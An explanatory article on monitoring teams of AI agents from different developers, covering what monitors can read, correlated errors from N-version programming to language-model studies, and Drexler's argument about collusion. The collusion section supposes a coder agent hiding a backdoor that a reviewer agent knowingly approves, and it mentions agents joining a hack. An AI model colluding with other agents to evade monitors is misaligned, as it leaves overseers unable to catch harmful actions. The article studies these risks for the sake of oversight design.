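# Monitoring teams of AI agents built from different developers' models

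## Mixed teams, their monitors and what each party can see

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists what usually surrounds the model: a profile that fixes the agent's role, a memory, a way of planning, a set of actions and a channel to other agents. Several agents that share a task form a team. In a typical team, one agent splits the job into parts, others look things up or write code, and another checks the result before the team delivers it.

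The agents in a team can run on different models. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model or training line, such as Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Llama (Meta) or Qwen (Alibaba). A team is uniform if all its agents run on one family, and mixed if they run on families from more than one developer. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "heterogeneous", for any team in which at least two agents have different underlying models. A large Qwen working with a small Qwen meets that definition, but the team is still uniform because both models belong to the same family and may share faults.

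The developer trains and serves a model, and the deployer assembles and runs the team. If a bank connects a Claude agent and a Qwen agent to handle its insurance claims, the bank is the deployer. Claude is a closed model because the bank can reach it only through an API, which takes requests over the internet and returns the model's output. Qwen has open-weight versions, which the bank can download and run on its own machines.

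### Why deployers mix models

Of the reasons to mix models, cost is the easiest to measure. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team of three agents to answer questions using a search engine. A verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient, a search agent looks for more, and an answer agent writes the reply. In one version, all three used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. In the other, the verifier still used Qwen, but the search and answer agents used Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half the size. The two versions performed almost identically, but the mixed one had 31.6% lower latency (waiting time) and 41.8% lower API cost.

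The cost figure is estimated from market prices of $0.30 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the larger model and $0.06 for the smaller. The saving is smaller than this fivefold gap would suggest because the verifier still runs on the expensive model and, going by those prices, probably accounts for about half of the tokens. The saving comes from using a smaller model, so a small Qwen would probably have saved about as much as a small Llama. Cost leads to a mixed team only when the cheapest adequate model for some role comes from another developer.

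Skill is a more direct reason to combine models from different families, since one developer's model may be better at code and another's at long documents. Wang and colleagues cite such complementary strengths as the appeal of heterogeneous teams, but in their tests adding a better model did not reliably improve the team. They compared pairs of strong models, pairs of weak models and strong-weak pairs on school mathematics, short Python programs and vehicle routing. On some tasks the strong-weak pair did worse than two weak models, which they attribute to the weak agent ignoring, simplifying or misreading the strong agent's long chains of reasoning.

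The remaining reason is to avoid dependence on one supplier. If every agent runs on one developer's API, an outage stops the whole team, and the deployer has little bargaining power when the developer raises prices or retires a model. However, switching suppliers in the middle of a task loses information. Current models generate reasoning before they answer, and a replacement agent from another supplier receives the earlier messages without that reasoning. Switching between models from the same developer can also lose it. OpenAI removes reasoning from the conversation when a deployer switches model family, and it counts GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as separate families, a narrower use of the term than above. Under the rules in *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to this feature, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can reuse reasoning that either of them produced.

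### What a monitor does

A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that scores an agent's actions and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. It misses harmful actions that score below the threshold and raises false alarms on harmless actions that score above it. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed cases but increases the number of false alarms.

Suppose a monitor scores two harmful actions at 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches one harmful action, misses the other and raises one false alarm.

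Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful action scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is a harmful action at 0.4 and a harmless one at 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

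A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a team performs 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If the monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, someone has to review about 108 alarms to find the eight harmful actions.

Deployers often respond to missed cases by adding a second monitor, which helps only to the extent that the two miss different things. If each misses one harmful action in ten, both will miss the same action about once in a hundred when their errors are independent. When their errors are identical, both will miss it once in ten, so the second monitor adds nothing. Error correlation measures this overlap, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. A false agreement occurs when two overseers accept the same false claim or harmful action, so neither raises an alarm. Correlated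 errors also weaken larger panels. A panel of nine judges whose errors are strongly correlated may provide no more information than two independent judges, in which case it has two effective votes.

### Six levels of access

A monitor can score only what it can read. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Level | Who can see it | Closed models, late 2026 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
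| Actions and tool calls | The deployer, whose software usually carries them out | Yes | Yes |
| Messages between agents | The deployer, if its own software passes them on | Yes, except where a developer's hosted tools encrypt them | Yes |
| Reasoning text | The developer in full; the deployer of a closed model as a summary at most | Summary on request from Claude, GPT and Gemini | In full, for example from gpt-oss |
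| Log-probabilities | The developer; the deployer if the API returns them | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off; some older GPT and Gemini models; none from Claude as of June 2026 or from Gemini 3.x | Yes, if the deployer runs the model |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model | No | Yes, if the deployer runs the model |
| Weights | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them | No | Yes, for example Llama and Qwen |

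A deployer whose own software carries the agents' messages can store and read every one, but may not be able to when the developer hosts the team. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a service in which a root agent creates subagents inside OpenAI's own systems, with no fixed limit on how many. OpenAI allows the content that its hosted agents exchange to be either plain text or encrypted. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how encryption affects an audit of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The session history on the user's machine holds the parent agent's instruction to a subagent only as ciphertext, so an auditor can read the subagent's result but not the instruction that led to it. OpenAI had given no official reason for this by July 2026, and commenters on the forum Hacker News suspected a defence against distillation, the training of a rival model on another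 model's output.

Mixed teams partly avoid this problem. A Qwen agent can't decrypt an encrypted OpenAI message, so anything one developer's model sends to another's has to be readable text at some point, and the deployer can log it then.

Reasoning text is the working that a model generates before its answer, and it may reveal a plan that the answer conceals. Access to it has narrowed. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, an older page from Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers had to contact their account team to get it from the Claude 4 models. For its current models, Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw text. A deployer can request a summary, which a different model writes; otherwise the reasoning field is empty. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the deployer can send back with the next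 request but cannot read. The model may refuse if asked to repeat its reasoning in the reply.

OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI returns a summary only to deployers who request one, and some must first verify their organisation. Google offers summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later models. For Gemini 2.5 and 3, Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking") describes each reasoning step as an encrypted signature, which is always present, and a summary, which can be empty. OpenAI cites distillation as a reason for stripping reasoning when a deployer switches models, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites it as a reason for restricting edits to the conversation around a reasoning block. Open-weight models are different, even when they come from the same developer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning of its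 open-weight gpt-oss models, which is not possible with its hosted models.

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to a token. Some APIs return it for each token in the answer and for a few of the most likely alternatives. A monitor can use log-probabilities to distinguish a "yes" at 99% from a "yes" at 51%, which look the same in plain text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, June 2026), a study by Meta researchers, left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither exposed log-probabilities to users, though GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did.

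That is a little too strong for GPT-5. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested the API got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, although requests for two or more alternatives per token often ended in a server error. For the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* still tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A deployer therefore has to turn reasoning off to get log-probabilities, which indicate the model's confidence, and cannot get them from the strongest models.

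Google has also stopped returning log-probabilities from its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the two newer models did not. A reply in the thread said this is intended for all 3.x models, but did not cover Gemini 4.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. A deployer can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that might, for example, tell true claims from false ones. Weights are the model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can compute everything higher in the table. Even Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Llama's developer, Meta, used hosted versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models because their computing power was limited. A monitor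 has much the same access to an open-weight model on someone else's server as to a closed one. One workaround for closed models is a surrogate, an open-weight model that processes the closed model's transcript so that a probe can examine the surrogate's activations instead.

Developers see far more of their own models. OpenAI monitors complete records of GPT-6 Astra's work inside the company, including its raw reasoning. It also monitors some customer traffic for misalignment. For the models covered, it checks requests to its newer Responses API but not to the older Chat Completions API. In some cases it can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

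In a mixed team, though, a developer can see its own model's agent in detail but little of the other agents' work. Anthropic could in principle read the activations of a team's Claude agent, but it sees the Qwen agent's work only where the deployer includes it in Claude's input. The deployer can follow the whole team, but it sees only the inputs and outputs of the closed models. No party has a complete view unless the developers and the deployer share what they have.

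### An example team

In one hypothetical team, five agents fix bugs in a software company's product. The planner, which assigns the work, runs on Claude Opus 5.5. The reviewer, which approves each fix, runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models are closed and show at most summarised reasoning. The search agent, which looks through old bug reports, runs on GPT-6 Luna, also closed, with reasoning turned off so that it returns log-probabilities. The coder runs on Qwen and the tester on Llama, both on the company's own machines.

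Coverage is the share of a team's agents and signals that a monitor can read. A monitor that reads actions and messages covers all five agents here, while one that needs log-probabilities covers three. Probes cover two, the coder and the tester, so they miss the agent that gives the orders and the agent that approves the results.

There are four views on how the company should monitor this team. The first is to mix model families on purpose and have them check each other, because different families will seldom fail together. The second is that they will fail together anyway, because their developers train them on similar data in similar ways. The third is to replace the three closed models and use only models whose internals the company can read. The fourth is to focus on checking every agent's messages and actions from outside, whichever models the team uses.

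## The case for mixing model families

The case for mixing model families comes from a software engineering technique called N-version programming. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification. All the programs run on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. Each program will have bugs, but people who work separately should make different mistakes, so the programs should fail on different inputs and the majority should usually be right.

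If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. A two-out-of-three vote is therefore more than 300 times as reliable as one program. Voting among three copies of one program would gain nothing, because they all have the same bugs. By the same reasoning, a second Claude agent is a poor check on the first, and a Gemini or Qwen agent is a better one.

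Two programs can't form a majority, but a disagreement between them can serve as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals and turned the lights red when the results differed. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and counting every answer on which they agreed as correct, which works only if the versions rarely agree on a wrong answer.

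N-version programming was used mostly in aircraft, railways and similar fields, because writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. Language models have lowered that cost, and according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started using them to generate many versions of the same program. Deploying several model families is easier still, because developers have already built them.

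Diverse software has drawbacks besides its cost. Airbus used it in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided this because keeping the versions separate would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

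### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson doubted that separate teams would fail independently. They suspected that people who solve the same hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, even if they never meet. To test this, they had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student, before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of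 a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, we would expect only about 126 inputs with multiple failures, a tenth of the actual number. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

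Programs from the two universities also failed together, so shared teachers don't fully explain the joint failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the common faults.

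Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate how far their result applies. They tested only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students who wrote them had less than a year's programming experience outside their degree. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it.

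The same data also support diversity, which people who cite the experiment against it tend to leave out. Littlewood and colleagues point out that Knight and Leveson also examined every two-out-of-three voting system that could be built from the 27 programs. On average, these systems were about ten times as reliable as a single program, far short of the roughly 640 times expected from independent programs with the same failure rates. The gain also varied a lot, and some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

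### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that teams with no contact can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, just because some inputs are harder than others.

Call θ(x) the difficulty of an input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on that particular input with probability θ(x) × θ(x). A user doesn't know in advance which input will come next, so the figure that matters is the average over all inputs:

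P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in any realistic case, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though their authors did not communicate. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

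The effect can be very large. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. The first makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. On the other four, the chances of failure are 10%, 60%, 70% and 30%. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of the inputs it receives, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, that figure would be 0.0034%. When the first program fails, the second also fails nearly two times out of three.

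Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a majority vote. They assumed a population of programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, with failures concentrated on a few hard inputs. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

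Voting does harm on some inputs. If 60% of all possible programs fail on an input, a single program has a 40% chance of getting it right, but a vote among a large number will almost certainly get it wrong. Similarly, if most models misjudge a subtle security hole, adding more models to a panel of AI reviewers would make it more likely that the hole gets through.

### Making the versions differ on purpose

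Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all the teams as draws from one population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption. A project manager can require the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing, and each method may then have its own hard inputs. If θA and θB are the difficulties under methods A and B, the formula becomes:

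P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Imagine two kinds of input, equally common. Programs built with method A fail on 20% of the first kind and never on the second, and programs built with method B do the reverse, so each program fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two programs built with method A fail together on 2% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A program built with method A and one built with method B never fail together. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended a model of redundant hardware in the same way and found that forced diversity can, in theory, do better than independence there too.

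The strongest theoretical argument for mixing families is that, if each family has its own blind spots, a mixed pair of monitors could outperform even two monitors that fail independently. Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each choose their own training data, architecture and safety training, which is a bigger difference than requiring one team to write in Pascal and another in Fortran.

Littlewood and Miller showed that diverse decisions during development make diverse behaviour likely. They also found the best way to spread that diversity in certain systems that work as long as any one version works. A set of monitors works this way if any one of them can raise the alarm. For two-out-of-three votes, they found no comparably simple rule without making assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

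Models from different developers are not necessarily very different, because developers train on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than expected from their error rates.

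### Is it harder for different models to collude?

The failures described so far are accidental, but two agents could also fail together on purpose. For example, a coder could hide a backdoor in a fix, and the reviewer could recognise it and approve it anyway. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that such collusion is avoidable even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. Many safety researchers had assumed that these systems would inevitably act as a single agent, which would make it pointless to have one check another. A later version of the argument, AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

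Drexler restated the argument in 2022 and listed conditions that make collusion easier, along with their opposites, which make it harder. The last column shows how they apply to the five-agent team that fixes bugs.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder | The bug-fixing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many | Five |
| Partial collusion | Enough to succeed | One defector ruins it | The coder and the reviewer may be enough |
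| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Five families, one common task |
| Communication | Anyone can reach anyone | Only through a few limited channels | Up to the company |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible | Many steps, partly visible to the others |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Missing or uneven | The agents probably know the set-up |

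Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the conditions that make collusion harder. A careful designer would have several different systems propose answers and others criticise those answers, limit communication between the systems, and start them afresh for each question. Copies of one model would work less well, and for some purposes Drexler would count any number of them as a single source of information.

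The most common reply is that intelligent systems will collude anyway. If twenty systems much cleverer than their designers would all do better by cooperating, each can predict what the others will do and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Systems with different goals can still split the gains. Only exactly opposed goals would remove the incentive, and nobody knows how to train those reliably. Drexler answers that critics need to show that systems would collude in every possible arrangement, while the case for diversity only needs some arrangements that prevent it. That is logically fair, but a deployer has to pick one arrangement and needs to know how likely it is to prevent collusion.

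Other objections apply to ordinary teams as well. Language models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so they share a lot of background knowledge. Limits on communication are difficult to enforce once agents work over the internet. Larger groups aren't always safer, either. Dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a plotter in a large circle has more potential allies. Some people who accept Drexler's argument for large groups still expect two unrestricted agents, such as an agent and its only monitor, to eventually collude as they become more capable.

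According to the table, mixing families changes only one of the six conditions, and only half of that one, because the agents still share a task. The company would probably gain more by limiting what the coder can send to the reviewer, or by having the reviewer review each fix with no memory of the last. Mixing families helps prevent collusion mainly when combined with such measures.

### Choosing models by measured difference

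A deployer can't work out from these arguments which families to mix. Tieman and Markou propose measuring how differently the candidate models write and ignoring who developed them. They argue that a group of near-identical agents can fail together, and give the example of the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents took part and few refused.

They start from an idea in information theory. The distance between two texts is the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other. No computer can calculate this in general, but ordinary file compression gives an approximation. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so if two texts follow similar patterns, it can store them together in much less space than separately. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x and C(xy) is the compressed size of both texts joined end to end, the normalised compression distance is:

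NCD = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Say x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the two together to 700. The distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If the texts had nothing in common, they would take 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. If y added almost nothing to x, the distance would be close to 0.

Tieman and Markou gave 100 open-ended chat prompts to 38 models from 20 providers and collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt. For each prompt and each of the 703 possible pairs of models, they matched one model's responses with the other's and averaged the distances between matched responses. They calculated the distances using a compressor called PPMd, which predicts each byte of a text from the bytes before it.

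This raw distance also depends on how long the responses are and which characters they contain, so a model that uses many bullet points and emoji will look different from one that doesn't, even if they reason alike. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times, which kept its length and characters but not their order. They then recalculated the distances on the shuffled texts. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line that predicts the real distance from the shuffled one, and subtracted the prediction from the real distance. A pair's score is the average of this remainder over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that the two models order their text more differently than length and characters alone would suggest.

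The control separates two pairs of models with nearly equal raw distances. Granite and Hermes went from a raw distance of 0.675 to a corrected score of −0.047, while GPT-5.6 and Grok went from 0.678 to +0.013. In Tieman and Markou's printed examples, Granite and Hermes wrote nearly parallel one-line titles, while GPT-5.6 and Grok expressed the same meaning but elaborated on it differently.

Tieman and Markou then tested whether the scores predict shared mistakes on completely different questions. The 38 models answered ten families of benchmarks, including school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and Humanity's Last Exam, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, and corrected for chance. They then compared the ranking of pairs by score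 with the ranking by shared mistakes, controlling for how capable the two models were, the gap in capability between them and how much their chat responses differed in meaning.

Pairs of models that write more differently tend to share fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmark families, from −0.031 on GSM8K to −0.452 on Humanity's Last Exam. This average correlation explains only about 5% of the variation that remains after the controls.

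Among pairs of models with the same score, those whose responses differed more in meaning shared slightly more wrong answers in the main analysis, and no fewer when Tieman and Markou measured meaning with better tools. Picking two models because they express different opinions may therefore not protect a deployer from shared errors.

The result depends somewhat on the method. With the better measures of meaning, the correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. With gzip, a common compressor that captures less of a text's sequential structure, it was −0.070, and combining gzip with the better measures made it slightly positive. Tieman and Markou also built three variants of the score, including one that removes each model's general tendencies and keeps only what is specific to the pair. The correlation stayed negative for all three variants with every compressor they tried, so the whole effect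 is unlikely to be an accident of one formula.

### What a better panel gains

A correlation across pairs doesn't guarantee a better vote, so Tieman and Markou also tested whether more diverse groups vote better. From the 501,942 possible groups of five among 38 models, they picked the 200 most diverse according to the score and compared them with random groups of equally capable models. A group gave an answer only if at least three of its five members agreed on it.

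| Per 100 questions | Selected groups | Random groups of equal capability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The selected groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than random groups of five. With 38 models from 20 providers, most random groups would already include several developers, so this gain comes on top of any from simply mixing developers. Requiring four of the five models to agree did not extend the benefit, as the selected groups then answered fewer questions and were right about as often when they did answer.

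In another test, when all five members were wrong, the selected groups settled on the same wrong answer less often than the random ones, but this result was less conclusive because the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

Monitors lose part of this benefit. Two models that both get a science question wrong may still give different wrong answers, which a vote can take advantage of, but two monitors that both miss a harmful action always give the same wrong answer. Monitors therefore benefit only if they are wrong together less often. Diverse pairs did better on this measure too, and all five members of a group were wrong together on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 in the selected groups than in the random ones. The gain is small, but it comes in the cases where no member of a panel would have raised the alarm.

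The measure is at least practical, because it needs only a model's visible responses. It therefore works for closed models, and 5,000 chat responses per model were enough. Tieman and Markou recommend using the score to check a pair of models. For choosing a larger group, they recommend a related distance that compares how two models relate to all the others. The software company could use the score to decide which of several competent models should review the Qwen coder's fixes. It might find that a model from an unfamiliar developer writes more like Qwen than Gemini does.

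Relying on Tieman and Markou's result for teams of agents would be risky, however, because they tested single answers to questions with known solutions. They did not test agents that use tools or work together over many steps, and they leave open whether the result holds for such agents. In a team, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a bias that two models share can grow as they pass work back and forth.

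## The case that model families fail together

The software company's five agents come from five developers, but the reviewer's approval may still not be an independent check on the coder's work. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that models from different developers can share training data, architectures and methods, and therefore blind spots. If the models are all wrong in the same way, the operator sees several reviewers agree, just as they would if the answer were correct. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

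### Why rival developers build similar models

Different developers train their models on some of the same text, including its mistakes. If thousands of web pages repeat an insecure way to store passwords, a Qwen coder may copy it and a Gemini reviewer may accept it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) adds that models may come to pick out the same patterns as they get better at capturing the same data. Other researchers dispute this idea, known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

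Developers also use similar training methods. After a model has learned from text, they usually train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Ross and colleagues suggest that this could push strong models towards the same responses whatever their architecture, though they tested neither explanation.

Some developers train their models directly on a rival's output. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*, Chinese labs seeking to extract GPT-6 Astra's capabilities are a growing group of its customers. If these reports are right, a Moonshot model could have inherited some faults from the GPT agent it checks. Neither report establishes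 how many errors a distilled model inherits.

Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). A deployer who pairs an American product with a Qwen agent for variety could end up with two agents based on Qwen.

Deployers reduce diversity further by choosing the same few models. Each wants the most capable model it can afford. Ross and colleagues see this as a collective action problem, in which everyone might be safer with a wider mix but no single deployer gains by picking a worse model.

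### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, where models answered multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves for comparison.

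When two models both got a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

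In the oddest case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got about 22% of the Helm questions (roughly 3,100) wrong and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They then used regression to estimate how a pair's characteristics affect its agreement. The last row of the table adds up the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

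| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different developers | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | No data | No data |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

The résumé figures are correlations between the models' deviations from the human ratings. They probably overstate how much the models' errors overlap, because an unusually high or low human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

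On Helm, accuracy affects how much models agree about six times as much as a shared developer does. On Hugging Face, accuracy matters less than either a shared developer or a shared architecture, and models of similar size also agree more. The Hugging Face set includes many models that individuals adapted from someone else's base model, while Helm mostly covers larger companies' own models. Helm is therefore closer to the choice that most deployers face, and in that data, switching developers adds little independence.

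The important measure for monitors, as for Tieman and Markou's panels, is how often two models are both wrong. We can estimate this from Kim and colleagues' other regressions. A typical Helm pair from different developers agrees on 69% of all questions, 24% of those that at least one model gets wrong and 60% of those that both get wrong. These figures are consistent with each model being wrong on about 29% of questions and both being wrong on about 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 8%. The correlation between their errors is therefore about 0.4, even though the models come from different developers.

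### Correcting for accuracy

Raw agreement is misleading because good models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to remove this effect:

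CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the models are right with probabilities a and b, and each question has k options, it is:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

The second part covers the cases in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get 80 right. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65.3% of the questions. If they are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and choose the same wrong answer on nine of those 12, they agree on 81%. CAPA is then (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

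When models return probabilities, CAPA uses them to calculate how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution. A model that leans 51–49 towards "yes" and one that leans 51–49 towards "no" therefore count as partly agreeing, not as completely disagreeing. For closed models that return no probabilities, CAPA can treat the chosen answer as 100% certain.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Developers reusing their own models can't explain this result, because the comparison excluded pairs from the same developer, but one developer distilling another's models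 could still contribute to it.

Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Difficulty could still produce some of the similarity, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and CAPA does not correct for that. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which fits the suspicion that similar training methods are partly responsible. Switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, did not seem enough to restore diversity.

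Even so, a more similar pair can be the safer choice if its models make fewer mistakes. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, fail together on about 15% of questions. Two that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, fail together on about 6%. But a deployer who assumed independence would expect 9% and 1%, and would underestimate the second pair's joint failures by a factor of about six.

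*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite of Goel and colleagues' trend, in which the best models err alike. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models correlated at about 0.90. However, this is one pair of models, and with only 62 tasks the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

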